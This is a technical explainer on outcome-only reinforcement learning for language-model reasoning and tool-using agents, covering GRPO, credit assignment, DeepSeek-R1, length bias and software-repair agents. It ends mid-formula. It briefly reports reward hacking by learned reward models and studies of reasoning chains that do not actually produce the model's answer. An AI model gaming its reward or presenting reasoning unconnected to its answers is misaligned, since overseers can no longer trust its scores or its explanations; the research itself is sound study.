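# Outcome-only reinforcement learning on long reasoning chains and agentic episodes

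## What is outcome-only reinforcement learning on a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward (a single number), and a training algorithm changes the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A large language model acts by writing text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one. Training adjusts the billions of numerical parameters that determine those probabilities.

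In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the reward for an attempt (also called an episode, rollout or trajectory) depends only on its end result. A model may write twenty thousand tokens of algebra, or spend sixty rounds editing files and running programs. Then a verifier, usually a program, compares the final number with the known answer or runs unit tests on the finished code. The result of this check is the outcome reward, the only feedback the model gets on the whole attempt. Other methods give intermediate rewards for progress or correct steps along the way. Imitation training requires someone to supply example solutions, which the model learns to reproduce token by token, whereas outcome-only training requires only a way to recognise a good result.

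The method came to wide attention in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on that chain and shows accuracy rising with more training, but does not specify exactly what was rewarded. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that OpenAI had published little about the training and that outside observers suspected human-written, step-by-step examples played a role. This makes o1 weak evidence about outcome-only rewards specifically.

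The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in early 2025. The peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that improved steeply on competition mathematics with no imitation stage beforehand. DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long. Soon afterwards, *SWE-RL* (2025) did so with a reward for code changes that resemble the ones human developers had made, and *Search-R1* (2025) trained models that query a search engine while they reason. Later agents wrote code, ran it and reacted to the result over dozens of rounds. By the summer of 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) had collected 69 papers on credit assignment alone, the problem of working out which of the many decisions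 in an episode caused its outcome.

### One training step

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step, the current model makes several attempts at each task in a batch. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 per update. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of agents that operate simulated everyday apps by writing code, sampled 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, or 2,880 per update.

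The verifier then scores every attempt. In mathematics, it reads the final answer from a prescribed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. In AppWorld, the benchmark with the simulated apps, a task might be to transfer money, and unit tests check the state of the apps after the agent finishes. Some episodes end without a verdict, and how training handles them is in effect part of the reward. *Explore More, Drift Less* scores an endless loop that runs into the turn limit as a failure, since the agent caused it, and discards only episodes that the server broke. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), on search agents, also discards certain failures that ran too long, so an agent can run out of turns without being penalized.

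Next the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an attempt did than a baseline, and in GRPO the baseline is the average of the attempts at the same task. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward at each token. That second model is typically about as large as the first, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that accurate predictions at every token are hard to train when only the last token carries a reward. GRPO drops the second model and gives every token of attempt $i$ the same advantage $A_i$.

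Finally the parameters change. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Nobody can differentiate a test suite, but nobody has to, because the parameters affect only how probable each episode is and not what reward it earns. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and from this the slope of the expected reward works out as

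$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is all the text before it, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gave that token, and $A$ is the advantage of the episode. This expression is the policy gradient. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general theory. Each gradient term is the parameter change that would make one token more likely. The update applies that change for every token in the episode if the advantage is positive, and applies the reverse if it is negative. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses the raw reward as $A$. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the episode.

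GRPO also uses clipping, which it takes from PPO. When one batch of attempts is used for several updates, the model moves away from the version that wrote them. GRPO therefore multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further from 1 once it leaves a set range. Guo and colleagues split each batch of 8,192 attempts into 16 updates, so clipping matters there. *Explore More, Drift Less* makes only one update per batch, so the ratio stays at exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

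### Eight attempts, one success

Suppose an agent tries eight times to repair a bug and the tests pass once. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. *Explore More, Drift Less* derives the general result that one success among $n$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$.

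If the successful attempt spent its first ten turns reading files unrelated to the bug, the GRPO update gives those turns the same advantage of +2.65 as the edit that fixed the code, and makes them more likely. If one of the failed attempts opened the right file at once, diagnosed the error correctly and then mistyped a variable name in its last edit, the diagnosis gets −0.38 like everything else in that attempt, and the model becomes slightly less likely to produce it again.

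Over many groups these errors tend to cancel. Suppose half of all attempts open the right file at once and succeed 20% of the time, while the other half succeed 5% of the time. The overall success rate is 12.5%, so opening the right file receives an average credit of +0.075 per episode before division by the standard deviation. A detour that doesn't affect the result averages zero. But individual episodes receive +0.875 or −0.125, so the method needs many attempts to detect an average as small as +0.075, and probably more as episodes lengthen.

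Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the task counts relative to other tasks, but keeps the seven-to-one ratio between the success and each failure. When four of eight attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a lone success weighs 2.65 times as much as each of four successes. A lone failure among seven successes gets −2.65. Some algorithms omit the division. Zhang writes even the GRPO formula without it, and REINFORCE leave-one-out, which *Search More, Think Less* adapts, compares each attempt with the mean of the others. With one success in eight, that would give +1 for the success and about −0.14 for each failure.

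If all eight attempts receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task provides no learning signal in that step. Under a pass-or-fail reward, only an informative group, one with both successes and failures, provides one. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) restricts its objective to these groups.

Even when all tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, their weight in the update can depend on the attempt's length. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each attempt before averaging over attempts, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt has a tenth the weight of a token in a 1,000-token attempt. *Explore More, Drift Less* instead averages over all the tokens in the batch, which gives each token the same weight.

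These updates keep concentrating probability on whatever has worked. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Higher entropy means more varied attempts; near zero, the eight attempts would be almost the same text. Entropy collapse, the loss of that variety during training, ends exploration. Many recipes add a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before training. The penalty's weight is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and 0.0001 in the AppWorld runs of *Explore More, Drift Less*. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, while *Explore More, Drift Less* keeps it because its runs revisit a small pool of tasks and would otherwise lose their variety.

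Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. An agent that repairs a bug one time in eight has a pass@1 of 12.5% on that task and a pass@8 of $1 - (7/8)^8$, or about 66%. Comparing pass@1 with pass@8 distinguishes tasks a model solves reliably from those it solves only occasionally.

### Reasoning chains and agentic episodes

In a long reasoning chain, the model reads the problem and writes without interruption until it reaches an answer, generating every token after the prompt itself. Each token it chooses is added to the text, and nothing else changes before it chooses the next one. All the randomness therefore comes from the model's own sampling, as Yang and colleagues note.

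An agentic episode consists of turns. In each turn, the model writes text or code, a tool runs, and the model reads the result, such as search hits, an error message, or the contents of a directory. The results become part of the model's context and influence everything it writes afterwards, but the model did not write them. They can differ from one run to the next, for example because a web page changes or a server times out. They also show only part of the situation, as when a database query returns only the rows that match.

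Developers therefore mask tool results from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that these tokens contribute nothing to the update. The probability of an agentic episode is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the policy gradient. Without the mask, training would treat a retrieved web page as the model's own decision and, after a success, make the model more likely to write such pages itself. *R-Search* (2025) gives a similar justification, citing noisy gradients and a misaligned objective, but keeps in the loss the passages of evidence that the model writes from retrieved documents. *Search-R1* compared training with and without the mask on a Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters. Training with the mask was more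 stable and produced a model that scored consistently higher.

The two kinds of episode also differ in length. Zhang gives typical ranges for well-known benchmarks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| ALFWorld, WebShop (simulated household and shopping tasks) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
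| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (bugs in real code repositories) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

These figures are rough, and training episodes can be much shorter. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained a software-repair agent with a limit of 80 turns and 36,000 tokens. That token limit is just over a third of the low end of Zhang's range for SWE-bench.

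Researchers call the length of an episode its horizon, but they may measure it in tokens, turns, dependent steps (steps that each need the one before to be right), clock time, or the time a skilled person would need for the task. A competition proof of 30,000 tokens takes one turn, while a shopping session of 20 turns may use fewer tokens. A single turn may also start a test suite that runs for an hour. A claim that a method handles long horizons therefore means little unless the unit is known.

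### Three degrees of purity

The strictest outcome reward is pass or fail. If a task has $M$ checks and an attempt passes $m$ of them, the reward is 1 when $m = M$ and 0 otherwise. *Explore More, Drift Less* uses this reward to train on AppWorld, without imitation training beforehand. The mathematics stage of *Reasoning Curriculum* also rewards correctness alone, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

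Partial credit sets the reward to $m/M$, the share of checks passed. The verifier still runs only once, at the end, so this is not an intermediate reward. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains AppWorld agents with this reward but, in evaluation, counts a task as done only if all checks pass. Published scores can also include partial credit. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports the average reward over four attempts on AppWorld, which is not a success rate because half-finished tasks raise it.

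The choice between pass-or-fail and partial-credit rewards changes what the model learns. If eight attempts at a task with five checks all fail, with one passing four checks and the other seven passing three, a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal. Partial credit gives rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, as if the best attempt had solved the task and the others had failed. This helps if passing four checks is a step toward passing five, but does harm if the attempt passed its fourth check with an approach that can never pass the fifth, which is the risk *Explore More, Drift Less* raises. The reward in *SWE-RL* is also graded, but it measures similarity to a reference solution, so a correct repair that looks different from the developer's can score low.

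Many systems combine an outcome reward with other training signals. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward depends only on the correctness of final answers, but their methods section adds an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek-R1 is much further from outcome-only training. It first learned to imitate thousands of example solutions (a "cold start"), then went through reinforcement learning that included a reward for keeping to one language, followed by another round of imitation training. Its last reinforcement learning stage also used learned models of human preference for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek-R1's results therefore reflect the combination of these methods and can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone.

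Rewards for agents can be more complicated. Open-ended search questions rarely allow an exact answer match, so *Search More, Think Less* uses another language model to judge whether the final answer is correct. A badly formatted tool call there ends the episode with a reward of 0. Even *Explore More, Drift Less*, whose subtitle contains the words "outcome-only", changed its reward when it moved from apps to software repair. A wrong patch received 0, while an episode that produced no patch to test, for example because of a crash or time-out, received −0.2. A group of episodes with no successes can then still provide a training signal, which favours submitting a wrong patch over submitting none.

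## What do reasoning models learn from a correct final answer alone?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test case because DeepSeek gave it no example solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained only to continue text, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems, but left out proofs because a program can't easily tell whether one is correct. The reward depended on the accuracy of the answer and, through the format reward mentioned earlier, on the tags around the reasoning, but not on what the reasoning said.

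*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint from DeepSeek, reports that the model's pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%.

The starting figure makes the gain look larger than it is, since a base model often fails to answer a question at all. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but went through conventional training on example answers and human preferences, is a harder comparison. Guo and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

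| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high school olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real repositories) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
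| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved most on tasks like the ones it trained on. Its score on real software bugs barely changed, and on IFEval it scored below its base model, which scored 58.6%. The later stages of DeepSeek-R1 fixed that weakness but added only two points on AIME. After the cold start alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised this to 74.0%.

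Memorised test questions probably don't explain the mathematics scores. Guo and colleagues admit that their filter could miss paraphrased questions from benchmarks released before 2024. But the base model's training text ends in July 2024, before the CNMO problems appeared, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero leads DeepSeek-V3 by more on CNMO than on AIME. The gains also came mostly on hard problems. Accuracy on the easiest three of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

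The model's responses grew longer throughout training. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, but the model could not learn to use more than 32,768 tokens until the developers raised the limit.

The wording of the responses also changed. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Longer responses would raise this count on their own, but length explains less of the change in "wait", which was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped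 to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment", which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, describes as the reported emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text.

### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, and Guo and colleagues give three reasons for dropping them. First, general reasoning doesn't divide into clearly defined steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because models may do it badly and human annotators can't do it at the necessary scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, where the trained model scores higher without reasoning any better, and the reward model then needs retraining. Guo and colleagues add that their failure doesn't show that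 the approach cannot work.

Long chains make it even harder to predict the final reward from a partial solution, because later text may revise or contradict what came before. This is a problem for PPO, which needs that prediction at every token. Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. The result depended on λ, a setting that controls how much PPO relies on its predictions at intermediate tokens. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common value of 0.95, but came close at 1.0, where the actual final reward counts in full at every token and the predictions serve only as a baseline.

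An outcome reward also reinforces recovering from mistakes. Suppose an attempt takes a wrong turn at token 2,000, corrects it at token 3,000 and ends with the right answer. A step-by-step grader would mark down the wrong turn, but GRPO credits the whole attempt, so the model becomes more likely to try something uncertain and then correct it.

### Four behaviours and where they come from

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, named four behaviours that make a chain of reasoning resemble a search. They studied them in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 6, 7 and 9 and a target of 66, a model's text might show them as follows:

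- Verification, or checking a result: "6 × 9 is 54, and adding 7 and 2 gives 63. The target is 66, so this is wrong."
- Backtracking: "Starting with 6 × 9 isn't working. I'll drop it and use the 6 somewhere else."
- Backward chaining, or working backward from the goal: "66 divided by 6 is 11, so the last step could be 6 × 11."
- Subgoal setting: "First I need to make 11 from 2, 7 and 9. 9 × 2 is 18, and 18 − 7 is 11."

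The list is incomplete and depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the same scheme to a range of open base models, but replaced backward chaining with enumeration (going through all the cases) because backward chaining wasn't relevant to its problems.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles for 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts per puzzle. Both started at a similarly low score, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate from around step 30. According to GPT-4o-mini's classification of the outputs, Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

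Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B already used all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and even more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. This matters because a policy-gradient update changes the probability of text that the model has sampled. If the model never backtracks in its attempts, rewarding correct answers cannot make backtracking more likely.

To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models with a short round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote example solutions that showed all the behaviours together, backtracking alone, or backtracking with one other behaviour. Llama models primed with examples that included backtracking then improved substantially under reinforcement learning and matched Qwen. Two control groups trained on examples without real reasoning, one with empty chains and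 the other with meaningless placeholder tokens as long as the real chains. Both ended at 30 to 35%, about the same as Llama without priming, so longer chains alone did not produce the improvement.

One set of examples showed the right behaviours but contained only wrong answers, yet Llama models primed on it did as well as those primed on correct solutions. The examples made the models produce varied attempts and check and revise them, and the reward during reinforcement learning then selected the attempts that worked, so the examples did not have to teach the models how to solve the puzzles.

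After priming with all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining, although each of these survived when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. Later in its own training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks in words and just tried combinations until one reached the target. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces whatever helps to reach it, even if it doesn't resemble a mathematician's careful reasoning.

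These experiments cover only small models and one puzzle, but they are consistent with other results. Guo and colleagues first tried base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. They concluded that the method needs a large model. But when they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. A base model's pretraining data therefore seems to matter as well as its size. Gandhi and colleagues found direct support for this when they further pretrained Llama on mathematical web text filtered for the four behaviours, after which its improvement followed the same trajectory as Qwen's.

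Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text also contained many reasoning traces, and that some of its web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add such data on purpose. So the model had been trained on examples of reasoning even though it skipped the cold start. The Qwen2-Math-7B result is some evidence that traces from earlier reasoning models aren't necessary, since that model came out in August 2024, a month before o1.

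### Reflection before training, and a bias toward length

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to several models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, and searched the responses with keywords and a language model. Nearly all the models showed some self-reflection. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha!" in one response and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in another.

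This is evidence against the idea that reflection first appears during reinforcement learning, but training may still greatly affect how often it occurs. Liu and colleagues found more reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in its base model. They also found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy, so a count of words like "wait" is poor evidence that a model reasons well. Researchers separately dispute whether training can produce anything the base model could not already do with enough attempts, mostly using pass@k.

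Their other objection concerns length. Developers had often read the growth in response length as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues showed that the GRPO objective can itself lengthen responses, and wrong ones in particular. The cause is the averaging over each attempt's tokens described earlier, which divides an attempt's contribution by its length. Ignoring clipping, attempt $i$, with $|o_i|$ tokens and advantage $A_i$, contributes

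$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

to the update, where $q$ is the question and $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$. The policy gradient has no such division, so every token should simply have the weight $A_i$.

Suppose a model makes an error after 900 tokens and will not recover from it. It can give a wrong answer at 1,000 tokens or continue and give one at 10,000, and the advantage is −1 either way. If the advantage isn't divided by the attempt's length, the choice to stop and the choice to continue both get a weight of −1, and over many attempts training favors neither. With the division, stopping gets −1/1,000 and continuing gets −1/10,000. Training then discourages stopping ten times as strongly, so continuing becomes more likely even though the extra 9,000 tokens don't help.

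The reverse happens when the attempt is already on course for a right answer. Stopping early then earns +1/1,000, while continuing earns only +1/10,000. A model trained with this bias learns to write short correct answers and long wrong ones. Average length can therefore rise without any improvement in reasoning, especially on difficult problems, where most attempts fail.

Several popular open-source versions of PPO contained the same division, which is not in PPO's published objective. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every text block has the same length. Longer responses under PPO are therefore not independent confirmation that longer reasoning emerges by itself.

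Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Wrong responses then stopped growing longer and longer, so part of the growth in length had come from these divisions. Accuracy held up. With Dr. GRPO and a reward for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 16.7% before training with the same prompt template.

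The choice of prompt template affects how much reinforcement learning appears to improve a model. The same base model averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question, but 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with that template would show a very large gain, but much of it would only recover accuracy the model already had without the template.

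It is uncertain how much the length bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, unlike the one Liu and colleagues criticise. If DeepSeek's code followed the published formula, something else made the responses longer. Guo and colleagues mention the KL penalty as another possible factor. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, which can discourage long responses. GRPO puts it in the loss instead, which avoids this effect.

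There is also evidence that the extra length is useful. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1's correct attempts used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A bias that lengthens wrong answers could not by itself produce this pattern. However, DeepSeek-R1 was also trained in other ways, so outcome rewards may not be the only cause.

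### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model may write a sensible chain of reasoning but get its answer some other way. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) asks how much the answer depends on the chain. Yu and colleagues cut the chain off after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. They then compare $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens, and average over every cut:

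$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model is committed to its answer before it starts to reason, every cut gives the same probability and CIR is zero.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

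Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic scoring. The starting model already followed instructions but had no reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The reward was a score between 0 and 1 based only on the answer. CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it finished below 0.1. SR fell on 17. Chains that started out important or sufficient tended to stay so, with a rank correlation between starting and final values of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

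A low CIR is ambiguous. A chain that finds the answer early and spends the rest of its length checking it would also score low, because most of the cuts come after the answer is settled. In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer immediately. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, it finished about 18 points more accurate.

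The way GRPO assigns credit may explain this. If a model can get a task right without its written reasoning, good and bad chains succeed equally often, so the credit for good reasoning averages out to zero. The chain can then decay into a vague plan while accuracy rises, as happened on a task that required a series of operations on a matrix. By contrast, CIR rose on some tasks, including Countdown. In Countdown, the model has to try combinations until it finds one that works, so the quality of its search affects the reward.

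Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and trained the model on example reasoning before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples, and the model learned to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers. The values at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed were approximately:

| Examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
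| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets. As in the Countdown experiments, a small amount of imitation changed the reasoning that reinforcement learning could build on. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies skipping the cold start with the opposite hypothesis, that human reasoning patterns might restrict exploration. Both positions may hold, since DeepSeek's base model was about two hundred times larger and already produced a good deal of reflection, while a 3-billion-parameter model on an unfamiliar puzzle may never produce a useful chain by itself.

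Yu and colleagues found that adding either CIR or SR to the reward, without any examples, also generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. The reward then depended on the reasoning as well as the outcome, however. On tasks where the model initially almost never succeeded, the added reward did not reliably raise accuracy, because it gave no information about how to solve them.

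## What do agents learn from one verdict after many tool calls?

An agent with tools can find out what it doesn't know, for example by reading a function's documentation before calling it or running the tests before submitting a patch. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether a reward at the end teaches such habits by counting how often the agent used them. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on AppWorld, in episodes of up to 40 turns. Its algorithm, LOOP, combines PPO's clipping with a leave-one-out baseline. The reward was the share of a task's unit tests that passed at the end, so the agent could earn partial credit.

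On AppWorld's normal test set, the share of tasks that the agent completed with every test passing rose from 39.2% to 71.3%. OpenAI's o1 reached 61.9%. On a harder test set, whose tasks involve apps absent from training, the agent improved from 21.0% to 45.7%. Its habits changed too. Compared with the starting model, the trained agent

- looked up documentation about 1.6 times as often,
- used "assume" and related words about 30 times less often,
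- filled in made-up passwords about six times less often,
- submitted several blocks of code in one turn, without looking at the results in between, about six times less often, and
- gave up after an error about a third as often.

The word count is the weakest of these measures, because a model can stop writing "assume" and still guess. But made-up passwords are actual guesses, and they also became rarer.

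The reward did not depend directly on any of these habits. If the agent makes up a password, the login fails, the tests that depend on it fail too, and the whole attempt gets less credit than one that looked the password up. Nearly every AppWorld task involves some function the agent has to learn about, so reading documentation helps across the whole training set. That probably makes its benefit easier to detect than the benefit of a choice that matters in only one task. With larger groups of attempts, *Explore More, Drift Less* later improved a model less than half the size by more than 50 points on the same benchmark.

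### Software repair

The model in *SWE-RL* makes no tool calls during training, although the paper is often grouped with work on agent training. The model reads a bug report, the full contents of the files that need changing and some files that don't, and writes a patch in a single response, within a context of 16,000 tokens. The reward is −1 if the patch has the wrong format. Otherwise it is the patch's similarity to the developer's patch, between 0 and 1, computed without running any tests.

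Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained this way for 1,600 steps. Given the right files and one attempt per bug, it repaired 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.4%. The share of its patches in the correct format rose from 12.2% to 95.6%. *SWE-RL* also trained a version by imitation, which formatted 96.2% of its patches correctly and repaired 29.6% of the bugs. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning the format, though the version trained with reinforcement learning repaired about five percentage points more of the bugs than the imitation version. The model's headline score of 41.0% comes from generating 500 patches per bug and using tests written by the model to choose one.

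The graded reward was important. A variant that rewarded only exact matches with the developer's patch still had an average reward of about zero at the end of training, because working patches can look very different from one another.

*SWE-RL* reports "aha moments" in which the model drops one suspect line of code and finds another, but it gives only selected examples and doesn't count how often they occur. Scores on other tasks are better evidence of a general change. Accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points on CRUXEval, which asks a model to work out a program's inputs or outputs. The MATH score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% under strict formatting rules, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% under lenient ones, so most of that gain again came from better formatting.

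In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud computing company, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as an agent that works over many turns. The agent had a command line, an editor and search tools, and could explore a repository until it submitted a patch. The researchers started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. They removed, among others, tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs, because training on them would have rewarded and punished the agent at random.

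The starting model often wrote malformed commands. Golubev and colleagues therefore ran it ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 episodes that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them, leaving out the turns with formatting errors. All the examples came from the model itself, so no stronger model was involved. Reinforcement learning followed in two stages, with ten attempts per task. The second stage doubled the maximum number of turns and extended the context from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. The pass@1 scores, in per cent, were:

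| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After reinforcement learning at 65,000 tokens | 35.7 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| After reinforcement learning at 131,000 tokens | 39.0 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

The training tasks also came from SWE-rebench, but Golubev and colleagues kept its May and June splits out of training. The first stage of reinforcement learning improved all three scores by 10 to 15 points. The model had already practised the command format, so formatting probably explains less of this gain than of the gain in *SWE-RL*. The second stage, which used longer episodes, added three points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the May and June splits. The final model also had twice as much context during evaluation as the earlier versions,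 which may account for some of those three points.

The reward was not purely pass or fail. An episode $\tau$ with $|\tau|$ turns received

$$R(\tau) + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\tau| < L \\[4pt] \dfrac{L - |\tau|}{T_{\max} - L} & \text{if } |\tau| \ge L \end{cases}$$

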